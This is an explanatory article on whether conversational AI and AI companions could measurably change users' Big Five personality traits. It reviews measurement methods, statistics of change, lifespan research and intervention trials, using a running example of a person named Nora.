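# Can conversational AI systems measurably reshape their users' personalities?

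## Personality traits and how change in them is measured

Personality traits are relatively lasting patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving on which people differ. They change slowly over adult life, though in recent trials people who set out to change a trait have reported doing so within months. Long use of conversational AI systems, programs such as ChatGPT that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language, might also shift a trait when nobody asked for it. This matters most for AI companions, meaning systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company sold them for that purpose. Estimates of how many people do this depend on the wording of the survey. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining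 the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, based on a May 2026 survey, counted social and emotional use more broadly and reported it among 27% of adult internet users, of whom 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Psychologists already had evidence that people's views of their own traits drift towards those of a conversation partner. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found a similar drift after one conversation with a chatbot. Whether that drift amounts to a change of personality depends on how traits are defined and measured.

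### The Big Five

Most personality research uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust towards others. Conscientiousness covers being organised, productive and responsible. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxious, low or volatile, and its opposite is emotional stability. Openness covers intellectual curiosity, appreciation of art and beauty, and imagination. Each trait is a scale, and people can fall anywhere along it.

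Researchers usually place a person on these scales with a questionnaire. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) introduced one of 60 short phrases, twelve for each trait. People rate how much they agree that each phrase describes them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Suppose a researcher measures Nora's extraversion. Nora answers 2 to "Is outgoing, sociable" and 4 to an item that describes a quiet person. Agreeing with the second item indicates less extraversion, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 and counts it as a 2. Nora's extraversion score is the average of all twelve answers, say 2.5. In one of Soto and John's student samples, the average score was 3.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, was 0.71. Nora is therefore about one standard deviation less extraverted than the typical student.

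Half of the twelve items are reverse-scored because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If all the items were positive, these people would look extraverted, agreeable and conscientious all at once. On a balanced scale, their agreement cancels out, so someone who answers 4 to every item scores 3, the midpoint.

### Trait, state and self-concept

Nora is quiet at work and talkative with her oldest friends. Her behaviour at any given moment is a personality state. States have the same content as traits (a person can be more or less extraverted this afternoon) but cover a much shorter time. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 18% to 33% of the variation in people's states comes from differences between people. The rest is variation within the same person from moment to moment, and extraversion varies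 the most of the five major traits. On one influential account, a trait is the long-run distribution of a person's states. Nora's extraversion would then be something like her usual range, and one lively evening, with friends or with a chatbot, would hardly change it.

Nora's questionnaire answers report her self-concept, which is her own view of what she is like. Self-concept is a decent guide to the trait. When Soto and John compared participants' ratings of their own extraversion with ratings by people who knew them, the two correlated at .69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For openness the correlation was only .42. But a self-concept can also change when the trait does not. Nora might come away from a flattering conversation convinced that she is more outgoing than she thought, rate herself half a point higher, and behave exactly as before.

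Wright and Jackson (2023) note in *Do Changes in Personality Predict Life Outcomes?* that measured change in a trait may reflect a change in how people think about themselves without any change in behaviour. One way to check is to see whether changes in trait scores go along with changes in people's lives. In their seven longitudinal data sets, covering 81,980 people, changes in traits sometimes predicted outcomes, including health status, degree attainment, unemployment and volunteering, over and above the level of the trait. Change had fewer effects than level, and they were never larger. These results give some reason to think that self-reported change over years reflects more than a change in how people see themselves, but much less reason to think so of a change in ratings an hour after a conversation.

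### Change in a group

Suppose a researcher measures Nora and two friends, Omar and Priya, who score 2.5, 3.25 and 4.0, and measures them again a year later. If all three scores rise by half a point, the group's average rises too, which is called mean-level change. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their position relative to one another, and researchers express it as the correlation between the two sets of scores. Here it is 1.0, the highest possible value, because everyone's score rose by the same amount. *Beyond stability* (1992) warns that such a figure doesn't show that individuals stayed the same, since everyone may have changed a lot in the same direction.

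Now suppose Nora and Priya swap places, so that Nora ends the year at 4.0 and Priya at 2.5. The average is still 3.25, so there is no mean-level change, but their order has reversed.

Real groups can come fairly close to this second case. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* (Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung, 2022) followed students at a US university for a year and a half, starting with 259 in the spring of their first year. Their average scores barely changed, while their positions relative to one another shifted a good deal more. Some of this apparent shift is always measurement error, which affects every questionnaire and lowers the correlation between earlier and later scores. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) compared the same people's traits across 50 years and found an average rank-order stability of .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement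 error.

Both statistics can miss people becoming more alike, a pattern that matters a great deal for AI. Suppose Nora and Priya each move halfway towards Omar, to about 2.9 and 3.6. The average and the order stay the same, and the correlation is still 1.0, but the spread halves. Scores would change in roughly this way if millions of people talked to the same few systems and drifted towards the same profile. Li and colleagues found that their participants' self-ratings did become more alike.

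Researchers compare results across questionnaires by converting differences between averages into a common unit, such as Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. If a group's average extraversion rises from 3.25 to 3.39 and the standard deviation is 0.7, d is 0.14 / 0.7, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

These labels can mislead. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, give the example of an obesity treatment in which patients lose an average of two pounds and the control group loses none. If patients vary little, d can be large even though a two-pound loss is trivial. The value of d also doesn't show how a change is distributed. A rise of 0.14 in the average could mean that everybody moved by 0.14 points, which no one would notice, or that one person in ten moved by 1.4 points, or two standard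 deviations, while the other nine stayed where they were. This difference matters for a technology with a very large number of users, because the second case would mean that many people had changed substantially.

### Change in one person

If Nora scores 2.5 in January and 3.0 in June, part of the difference may be error, for example if she was tired or read an item differently. Jacobson and Truax set out the reliable change index as a test psychotherapy researchers could use to tell which individual patients had changed.

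Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, takes the derivation step by step. Any score is a true score plus an error. The typical size of the error depends on how much people vary and on the questionnaire's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how consistently it measures people who have not changed. For a single score the typical error is SD × √(1 − reliability). A change score contains two errors, one from each occasion, so its typical error is larger by a factor of √2. Dividing the observed change by that quantity gives the index:

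reliable change index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

If scores differed only because of measurement error, the reliable change index would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases, so researchers conventionally count a value outside that range as reliable change.

With a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.85, both realistic for extraversion on a five-point scale, the typical error of a change score is 0.7 × √0.30, or 0.38. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.75, so Nora's score would have to rise from 2.5 to about 3.25 before anyone could tell the change from error. That is roughly one standard deviation, and it means shifting her answer by a full step on about nine of the twelve items. Her actual rise to 3.0 gives an index of 1.3, well below the 1.96 needed.

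The threshold is even higher for some other traits. Measured in standard deviations, it depends only on reliability. When Soto and John retested 110 students after eight weeks, the correlation was .84 for extraversion and .76 for agreeableness, which puts the thresholds at about 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations. Some researchers consider 1.96 too strict and use 1.645, which would lower Nora's threshold to 0.63 points but produce more false alarms.

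Among 1,000 users of an AI companion whose personalities had not changed, the usual cut-off would flag about 50 as changed, half upwards and half downwards, so a count of "reliably changed" users means little without a matching count among non-users. A change below the cut-off proves nothing either way, and Blampied calls it "indeterminate". Nora may well have become a little more extraverted, but two questionnaires are too imprecise to show it. Change is easier to detect in a group's average, because individual errors largely cancel out. A big enough study can establish an average shift of 0.14 points without being able to show that any particular member has changed.

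### How scores move when the trait does not

The reliable change index deals with random error. It offers no protection against influences that push answers in a particular direction.

Questionnaire scores can also change because the questions come to mean something different to the person answering them. Suppose Nora has talked to an AI companion every evening for six months and now counts those conversations when she rates how "sociable" she is. Her rating rises because the word covers more than it used to. This violates measurement invariance, the requirement that a questionnaire measure the same thing in the same way on each occasion. To test for it, psychologists fit a statistical model in which each item keeps a fixed relation to the trait and only the level of the trait can change. If that model fits the answers clearly worse than one that lets those relations change, a change in the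 trait alone cannot explain the change in the answers.

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, using data from a trial in which a smartphone chatbot coached people for three months towards a trait change they had chosen. The 110 participants who wanted to become more extraverted reported a large rise in sociability (d = 0.89), but their assertiveness (0.12) and energy (0.20) did not change significantly. The overall score alone would have suggested a general rise in extraversion, when they had reported becoming more sociable. However, Wright and Jackson point out that people judge themselves against a reference group, which can change. If Nora starts to compare herself with an endlessly patient chatbot, she may rate herself lower on every agreeableness item, and the test could not distinguish that even shift from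 a real fall in the trait.

Regression to the mean is a simpler problem. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, because their first scores were partly due to luck. Jacobson and Truax estimate a true score by multiplying the observed score by the test's reliability, then adding the group average multiplied by one minus the reliability. For Nora this is 0.85 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 3.25, or 2.61. She should therefore score about a tenth of a point higher on a second test even if nothing has happened to her.

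Regression to the mean matters wherever people take up something because they are at a low point, which may well be true of many who turn to an AI companion. In the coaching trial, participants who wanted to be more extraverted began about 1.1 standard deviations below the others on sociability. Regression could explain a rebound of perhaps 0.2 standard deviations, far less than the 0.89 they reported. Friends and relatives had also rated them as less sociable at the start, so their low scores were not just chance. In a similar group, a gain of only 0.2 would not count as evidence unless a comparison group had started equally low.

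Self-reports are also subject to demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want. Suppose Nora has spent three months using an app designed to make her more outgoing. When she rates the phrase "Is outgoing, sociable" for the second time, she knows which answer would count as success. She may choose it without lying, because she has put in the effort and would like it to have worked. Reverse-keyed items don't help, because she can tell which answer would count as success on those too. Demand effects are probably weaker when nobody has set out to change participants' personalities, but people who fill in a personality questionnaire straight after talking to a chatbot still have a fair idea of what the researchers are looking for.

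### What would count as reshaping a personality

Bauditz and colleagues quote a definition of traits as patterns "consistent over time and across relevant situations". By this definition, a change in personality has to last well beyond the mood of the latest conversation and show across situations. Olaru and colleagues' data include a follow-up three months after the coaching ended, which is a sensible minimum for showing that a change lasts. If Nora chats freely with her AI companion every evening but is as silent as ever in meetings, she has acquired a habit in one setting, and her extraversion is about the same as before.

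The remaining requirement, that other people can see the change, is meant to distinguish a change in the trait from a change in self-concept. Researchers test this with informant reports, which are ratings by a friend, partner or relative. The requirement is hard to meet. Observers in the coaching trial mostly reported small changes that were not statistically significant, though there were fewer observers than participants and the analysis had less power to detect change. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between the changes students reported in themselves and the changes reported by people close to them. The students may have been wrong about themselves, or the people close to them may have relied on an old impression and missed the change. Informants are also a better check on some traits than on others, as the gap between .69 for extraversion and .42 for openness suggests.

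If Nora rates herself as more outgoing but nobody around her sees any difference, the safer conclusion is that her self-concept has changed. That change can still have consequences. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who saw themselves as highly extraverted were more likely to seek out company and to set career goals that involved social contact.

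## How traits change over adult life without any intervention

If Nora rates herself as more outgoing after a year with an AI companion, some of the change might have happened without it. Traits change gradually with age, and they may also shift when people start a job or a relationship.

### Which traits rise and which fall

Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006), in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course*, pooled results from 92 samples in a meta-analysis. People became more conscientious and emotionally stable as they aged, especially between 20 and 40. They also became more socially dominant, which is one part of extraversion. Social vitality, the other part, and openness both rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Agreeableness changed only in old age. Longer studies found more change, as one would expect if small changes accumulate.

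Many of the samples available in 2006 were small, and their questionnaires often matched the Big Five only loosely. Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues (2022), in *Personality stability and change*, therefore pooled studies published since 2005, with 242,542 people in the analysis of average change. Traits again moved towards greater maturity. The total change over a lifetime was slightly smaller than in earlier estimates, except that emotional stability rose more, and more consistently.

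The 2006 results are doubtful evidence for claims about later adulthood. They imply that conscientiousness rises by about half a standard deviation between ages 30 and 70. In *The black box of meta analysis*, Schimmack (2019) traced the studies behind that estimate and found 19, with a total of 5,144 participants who were at least 30 at the start. One study supplied 2,274 of those participants and found no significant increase. Several of the others did not report average scores.

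*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panel studies, which survey the same people year after year, from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Among 166,971 people, estimated average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15. Openness was 0.54 lower and neuroticism 0.40 lower, while conscientiousness was 0.48 higher and agreeableness 0.22 higher. Life satisfaction was 0.51 lower. In a separate survey, 887 US adults rated how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and they rated the Big Five traits as changing less than nearly all the others, including life satisfaction.

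### How far people keep their places

Rank-order stability rises as people grow up. Earlier estimates of the correlation between two measurements about seven years apart were .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn and colleagues also found that stability rises through early life, but increases little after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) examined two representative panel studies and concluded that stability declines in old age, largely because people's health changes. A study that loses its sickest participants could miss this decline.

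How people rank on a trait relative to their peers changes most before 25, so teenagers who use AI companions would shift in rank a good deal even if the companions had no effect. Narrow traits also shift more than broad ones, according to the 2022 meta-analysis, so a change in sociability alone is less remarkable than a change in extraversion as a whole.

Many people's personalities change during adulthood. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* followed participants for 50 years and found that between 20% and 60% of them, depending on the trait, changed by more than measurement error would explain. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed students from an average age of 21 to 26. By the reliable change index, neuroticism fell in 18.8% of them and rose in 7.0%, while error alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction. It would therefore not be unusual for a quarter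 of AI companion users to change reliably in neuroticism over five years.

The medical students also show how much change the index can miss. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large change for five years, but only 14.3% of them showed a reliable increase.

### The maturity principle and its causes

Conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability typically rise from adolescence into adulthood, a pattern psychologists call the maturity principle. These traits are "mature" in the sense that they help people keep a job or a relationship.

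The principle describes an average, and Wright and Jackson point out that some people become more neurotic with age while most become less so. It also may not hold for every population. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found that all five traits declined slightly, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. Education, age at immigration and preferred language explained little of this. Half the participants were past 37 when the study began, so it may have missed the years in which people mature fastest, but a small rise would still have been expected. The medical students were at the age when people mature fastest, yet they became less conscientious by a quarter of a standard deviation.

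Psychologists have long disagreed about why people mature. Some attribute it mainly to genes, and think that traits develop on a biological timetable, much as height does, and that a new job or a marriage barely affects them. Others attribute it to social roles. An employer expects punctuality and a partner expects consideration, and someone who meets such expectations every day for years may develop different traits. The average curve fits both accounts, because most people take on adult roles at about the age when a biological timetable would have them mature anyway. Researchers also can't test the accounts by assigning people to jobs and marriages at random. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues review the dispute in *Personality Trait Stability and Change* and concede that psychologists still know little about when, why and how traits change.

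An AI companion that someone talks to every evening could conceivably change that person's traits if traits respond to what others expect and reward every day, but it should make little difference if traits follow a biological timetable.

### Life events

If social roles drive maturation, traits should change around the time people enter or leave a role. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a meta-analysis of 44 studies and 121,187 people, covering ten events from a first job to the death of a spouse. The studies measured people's traits before and after the event, on average about two and a half years apart.

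Most of the changes were too small to tell from zero. Ten events and five traits make fifty possible effects, and eight were statistically significant:

| Event | Significant change in a Big Five trait, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First job | Conscientiousness +0.28 |
| Graduation | Emotional stability +0.16 |
| Unemployment | Emotional stability +0.10, conscientiousness −0.06 |
| New relationship | Conscientiousness +0.15 |
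| Marriage | Openness −0.18 |
| Birth of a child | Extraversion −0.10 |
| Divorce | Conscientiousness +0.10 |
| Separation, widowhood, retirement | None |

The effect of a first job fits the social account well, although the evidence comes from only 612 people. Parenthood fits it badly, since conscientiousness did not detectably change after the birth of a child, even though few roles demand more responsibility.

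The result for unemployment is odd, since losing a job should hardly make people calmer. Perhaps some of them already feared for their jobs when they filled in the first questionnaire. A comparison group of similar people who kept their jobs would help to settle this, but two thirds of the studies had no comparison group. Van Scheppingen (2024) argues in *The crucial role of comparison groups when studying life events* that the meta-analysis may therefore have picked up changes that would have happened regardless of the event. However, Bühler and colleagues obtained broadly similar estimates from studies with and without comparison groups. Both sides agree that the average effect of a single event is small.

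People also differ in how they react to the same event. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reviewed 23 studies, with 82,374 participants, that tried to explain these differences. Nobody has yet identified a set of characteristics that reliably predicts them. The same could be true of AI companions. A study might then find a negligible average effect even if some users changed a lot, and researchers would be unable to predict which ones.

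Judging roughly by these averages, though, a large average effect from conversational AI would be surprising. A new romantic partner changes most people's lives far more than a new app does, yet is associated with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in one trait and no detectable change in the other four. People who deliberately work on a trait can report larger changes, but someone who chats to an AI companion for company isn't trying to change a trait.

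### Ageing, generations and the times

Suppose Nora, who was born in 1990, scores 0.1 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness in 2020 than she did in 2010. The change could come from aging, but it could also come from a period effect, which is the effect of something that affects everyone alive at a given time, such as a recession or a pandemic. Comparing Nora at 30 with Omar, who was 30 in 2010, removes the difference in age. But Omar was born ten years earlier, so their scores may also differ because of cohort effects, which are lasting differences between people born at different times.

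Age, period and cohort are impossible to separate by data alone, because a person's age is simply the current year minus the year of birth. Write a trait score as

score = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

and then add any number to a and c while subtracting it from p. Every predicted score stays exactly the same. For example, a rise of 0.01 for every year of age, with no other trend, fits the data exactly as well as a world in which ageing does nothing, the times raise everyone's score by 0.01 a year, and each later birth year lowers it by 0.01. Surveying more people does not help. Researchers have to assume something about at least one of the three effects.

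*Beyond age and generations* (Roemer, Bonner and colleagues, 2025) examined how much these assumptions matter, using four sets of repeated surveys that reached more than two million people between 2003 and 2022. Many earlier studies had assumed that one of the three effects was zero. This choice could change the conclusions dramatically, more so for differences between generations than between ages. The paper instead assumed only that ageing moves traits in a certain direction. It found that extraversion, openness and conscientiousness rose over the period, while later generations were lower in extraversion, openness and neuroticism and higher in agreeableness.

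With openness, a historical trend or a change in who takes part in a survey can easily be mistaken for an effect of ageing. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* contrasts two analyses of the same internet personality survey. Older people were less open than younger ones in answers from 1998 to 2000, but more open in answers from 2003 to 2009. The effect of ageing can hardly have reversed in a few years.

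Following the same people over time does not solve the problem either, as Nora's case shows. *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, raises this objection to research using the German panel, one of the eight that Wright and colleagues used. It attributes most of the variation to differences between generations, finds very little change within people, and interprets shifts over short intervals as period effects. Wright and colleagues allowed for period and cohort in their model, but only as irregular departures from a continuous age trend, so a steady historical trend could still be counted as ageing in their estimates.

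Mass adoption of AI would be a period effect. Suppose chatbots made people of every age slightly more agreeable each year. A researcher who assumed no period effects would report that agreeableness rises with age. If younger people used chatbots much more than older people, the same influence could look like a difference between generations.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit chatbots with a trend that began before them. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can't account for the rises in extraversion, openness and conscientiousness that Roemer and colleagues found. If surveys show these traits have kept rising since then, the older trend may simply have continued. Detecting an effect of AI requires comparing people who used it more with people who used it less over the same years, because national averages alone can't separate the two explanations.

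### Changes that come and go

Trait scores can also change within weeks, and not always in the direction of the long-term trend. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, Anglin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) gave students a personality questionnaire at the start of the autumn semester and again two thirds of the way through. They tested three competing predictions. If traits are stable, scores should not change in so short a time. If the maturity principle already operates within a semester, conscientiousness and agreeableness should rise and neuroticism should fall. If students respond to their current situation, a growing workload should make them less conscientious and more neurotic.

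Conscientiousness fell, as the situational account predicted. Agreeableness and openness also fell, which none of the three accounts had predicted. The results for neuroticism and extraversion were inconclusive. The students also reported more stress, less social support and worse health habits than at the start.

These declines probably don't last. Other studies find that conscientiousness rises over the college years, and one found a rise between the start of the first semester and the start of the second. A student who is tired and behind on coursework in November may well disagree with "I am organised" and agree with it again in January. Anglin and colleagues measured students only twice, so they could not tell whether the scores recovered. After seeing the results, they suggested that students may have to struggle with new demands before those demands help them mature.

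If Priya started using a chatbot in September and filled in a second personality questionnaire in November, she might well score lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

### How much change in a year is normal

Several estimates of how fast traits change with age are close to 0.01 standard deviations a year. The 2006 meta-analysis implies that conscientiousness rises by half a standard deviation in 40 years, or 0.0125 a year. Replication Index's *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (2021) cites a review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff that estimated a change of one T-score point per decade, which is 0.01 standard deviations a year because T-scores have a standard deviation of 10. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* reports a change of about half a standard deviation over half a century, which is also about 0.01 a year.

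These are net rates, and they understate movement when a trait rises for some years and falls for others. Wright and colleagues therefore also added up the change from each age to the next without regard to its direction:

| Trait | Net change per year | Average change per year in either direction | Largest change between two consecutive ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.010 | 0.017 | −0.099 |
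| Agreeableness | +0.003 | 0.020 | −0.079 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.006 | 0.026 | +0.113 |
| Neuroticism | −0.005 | 0.019 | −0.080 |
| Openness | −0.007 | 0.021 | +0.081 |

A reasonable benchmark is that a group's average on a trait moves by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, of which 0.01 or less remains as lasting change in one direction. The 0.02 figure is probably a little too high, because it adds up changes regardless of direction and so counts random error in the yearly estimates as movement.

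On the twelve-item extraversion scale, which has a standard deviation of 0.7, the benchmark equals 0.014 points. The average would shift that much in a year if one person in six changed a single answer by one step and nobody else changed. Very few studies of AI could detect a shift this small. Wright and colleagues calculated that they would need 54,497 people to detect a difference of 0.021 with near certainty under a strict test.

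A small effect of 0.2 standard deviations would equal about ten years of ordinary trait change. If it appeared after three months of chatting and lasted, ageing could not plausibly explain it, but a stressful semester or a wider social trend might. The benchmark of about 0.02 standard deviations a year is also too low for the ages at which traits change fastest. Conscientiousness rose by 0.11 between one pair of consecutive ages, more than five times the benchmark.

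## Trials of deliberate trait change through therapy, goals and exercises

People in therapy typically report more trait change within six months than they would in ten ordinary years. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that tracked people's traits during an intervention, usually a clinical treatment. The studies included more than 20,000 people, by the University of Illinois's count. Trait scores changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. On Nora's extraversion questionnaire, an increase of that size would mean moving three of her twelve answers up one step.

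### Traits in therapy

Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Patients with anxiety disorders changed more than any other group, and patients in treatment for substance use changed least. The type of therapy seemed to make little difference, but the studies were generally too small to test this well. In an article for clinical psychologists, Roberts points out that the average study had only 91 participants. A study would need about 400 to detect the difference that optimists expect between therapies, which is perhaps 0.2 standard deviations.

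Most of the change came in the first month of treatment, and little came after the third. Roberts found this the most surprising result in the review, because no existing account of personality predicts change that fast. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that after about three months, emotional stability had risen by roughly half as much as it does over an adult life. The change is still modest for any one person. "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert," Roberts told the University of Illinois.

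Change this fast could be a change of mood rather than personality. People often start therapy when they are depressed, and depressed people will probably agree with questionnaire items about worrying a lot and feeling low. When the depression lifts, their neuroticism scores fall, even if they are as prone to anxiety as ever. The best way to check would be to measure both depression and neuroticism and see whether the fall in depression accounts for the fall in neuroticism. Too few of the 207 studies had done this, so Roberts and colleagues relied on three indirect tests.

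The first test compared treated people with control groups in true experiments, and the treated people changed more. This controls for regression to the mean but not for mood, since therapy is supposed to improve mood. The second test used programmes for people who were not in distress and so had no depression to recover from, and they changed too. Roberts argues that placebo effects can't explain this result either. That seems too strong, because healthy people who sign up for a programme expecting it to work may well report that it did.

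The third test was whether the changes lasted. About 50 of the studies followed up with people well after treatment had ended, and the changes persisted for more than a year with no sign of fading. This is the best of the three tests, although recovery from depression can also last for more than a year. The distinction between mood and trait starts to matter less when a change lasts that long, because someone who has been calmer for years, at work and at home, has become more emotionally stable in the ordinary sense, whatever the cause.

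Roberts's conversations with clinicians suggest that most therapists don't set out to change traits, even when they treat personality disorders. Therapy is therefore the closest example in this literature of trait change that nobody requested, which makes it an important precedent for AI companions. The precedent is imperfect because a patient who wants to feel less anxious is already asking for something very close to lower neuroticism.

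### Goals and weekly challenges

Most people are not in therapy, but wanting to change a trait is very common. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys in which 85% to 95% of people wanted to move towards the more desirable end of each Big Five trait. When researchers asked people only whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds named something. The wish often comes from dissatisfaction. According to *Personality Change*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, the people who most wanted to be more extraverted were unhappy with their friendships, emotions, recreation or sex lives. People who start out low on a trait also tend to want more of it, so some of their later gains will be regression to the mean.

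In two 16-week experiments reported in 2015 in *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley found that participants who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to rise on it, relative to those who did not want more. Hudson and Fraley also randomly assigned some participants to set themselves weekly goals. One version of this exercise had no effect. The other trained people to form implementation intentions, which are specific plans for when and how to act, such as "Invite two friends to lunch on Tuesday", and it helped them change. Many participants had written vaguer goals, such as "be more social". Robinson and colleagues, however, measured people twice, a year apart, and found no relation between how they had wanted to change and how they had changed.

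Hudson, Briley and colleagues wanted to know whether wanting to change is enough or people also have to act on it. They followed 377 students in personality psychology courses for a 15-week semester. At the start, each student chose which traits to work on, and 60% chose emotional stability, 53% extraversion, 48% conscientiousness, 29% openness and 19% agreeableness. Every week the students filled in the same 60-item questionnaire that Nora did and accepted between one and four "challenges" from a list written for their chosen traits.

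If Nora had taken part and chosen extraversion, an early challenge might have been to say hello to someone new. A later one would have been to introduce herself and ask the person at least two questions. The following week she would have reported how often she had done it. Challenges for emotional stability, such as exercise, meditation and writing a journal, were less direct because nobody can simply decide to stop feeling angry.

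The students who completed more challenges gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to finish the semester 0.17 standard deviations higher in extraversion, while one who completed none could expect to fall by about 0.14. Harder challenges did not reliably work better than easy ones. Choosing a trait made no difference once the analysis accounted for how many challenges a student had completed.

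Accepting challenges without doing them appeared to lower students' trait scores relative to those of other students. This result needs some caution because, for extraversion, the number of challenges accepted and the number completed correlated at .90, so few students accepted many and completed hardly any. When Hudson and colleagues looked at accepted challenges alone, they found no harm on average and no general benefit.

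Nobody assigned the challenges at random, so the study does not prove that behaviour changes traits, though it is often read that way. Students whose confidence was already growing would have found it easier to complete challenges such as talking to strangers, and their scores would have risen anyway. The students also reported their own completions, and only 115 of them were still answering in week 15. It is still plausible that behaviour changes traits, because Hudson and Fraley's successful exercise was randomized and also relied on concrete plans, but that support comes from one success in two attempts.

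### Programmes built around a trait

Since then, researchers have designed programmes specifically to change traits. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn reviewed this work in 2024. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that their review found average effects of 0.33 standard deviations for emotional stability and 0.38 for extraversion in online programmes. These effects are close to the average for therapy. Participants in such studies were mostly young adults, and most of the evidence came from questionnaires.

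Küchler and colleagues tried to fill both gaps. Their programme in Heidelberg had eight weekly two-hour sessions in small groups that mixed younger and older adults. The first half covered stress and emotion regulation, and the second covered social skills, which participants practised with video feedback. Between sessions they had daily tasks and a "training buddy". The 165 people who completed the programme were a determined group, drawn from 1,019 people screened, and had paid a fee of up to 80 euros. None had scored above the cut-offs for depression or anxiety.

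Participants completed a questionnaire and an Implicit Association Test, which infers how people see themselves from how quickly they sort words. Suppose Nora has to press one key for words like "I" and "talkative", and another for words like "they" and "quiet". If she is faster with this arrangement than when "talkative" shares a key with "they", she associates herself with being talkative, which psychologists call an implicit self-concept. People find it harder to present themselves favourably on this test than on a questionnaire, because the score depends on fractions of a second.

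| Average score | Before | After eight weeks | A year after the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, questionnaire: younger | 2.86 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| Emotional stability, questionnaire: older | 2.85 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire: younger | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.29 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire: older | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.29 |
| Emotional stability, implicit: younger | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
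| Emotional stability, implicit: older | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Extraversion, implicit: younger | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Extraversion, implicit: older | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Self-rated emotional stability rose by about 0.65 standard deviations, roughly twice the average in the 2024 review, and was still as high a year later. Extraversion rose by about 0.3 and then fell. Küchler and colleagues call the decrease small, but the averages in the table imply that more than half of the gain was gone after a year. Only 100 of the 165 participants answered the final questionnaire, so neither figure is precise.

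Younger and older participants changed by about the same amount, which the researchers had not expected. The older ones did more of the weekly tasks, which may have made up for slower learning. Traits change less after early adulthood, and this result suggests that older people may be just as able to change but have less reason to and face fewer events that push them to.

Some of the results are hard to explain by the content of the sessions. The social skills training came in the second half, yet self-rated extraversion rose about twice as much in the first half, when the sessions dealt mainly with stress. Meeting a group of strangers every week may itself have been practice in being sociable, or people who had just joined a self-improvement course may have rated themselves more favourably on everything. The trial had a waiting-list control group, but this analysis followed only those who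 had the training, so it can't separate the effect of the programme from the effects of time or repeated testing.

*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, by Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues (2025), compares trained people with a waiting list, but the trial is very small. It recruited 38 people with multiple sclerosis, all of them fairly low in conscientiousness, and 22 healthy people aged 60 or over, and 44 of the 60 completed it. The trained group learned what conscientiousness is, chose the values that mattered most to them and turned these into specific goals, such as reading a religious text for five minutes every weekday night. An app tracked their progress for 12 weeks, and a coach called regularly to discuss it.

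Conscientiousness rose more in the trained group than in the waiting-list group. The difference was statistically significant on one questionnaire (p = 0.015) and just short of significance on the other (p = 0.053). Jaworski and colleagues report a large gain of d = 0.93 within the trained group, but this figure is not comparable with most others in this literature. They seem to have divided the gain by the spread of individual changes, which is much narrower than the spread of people's scores. The average rose from 40.2 to 44.5 on a scale where the general population has a standard deviation of 10, a gain of about 0.43 standard deviations.

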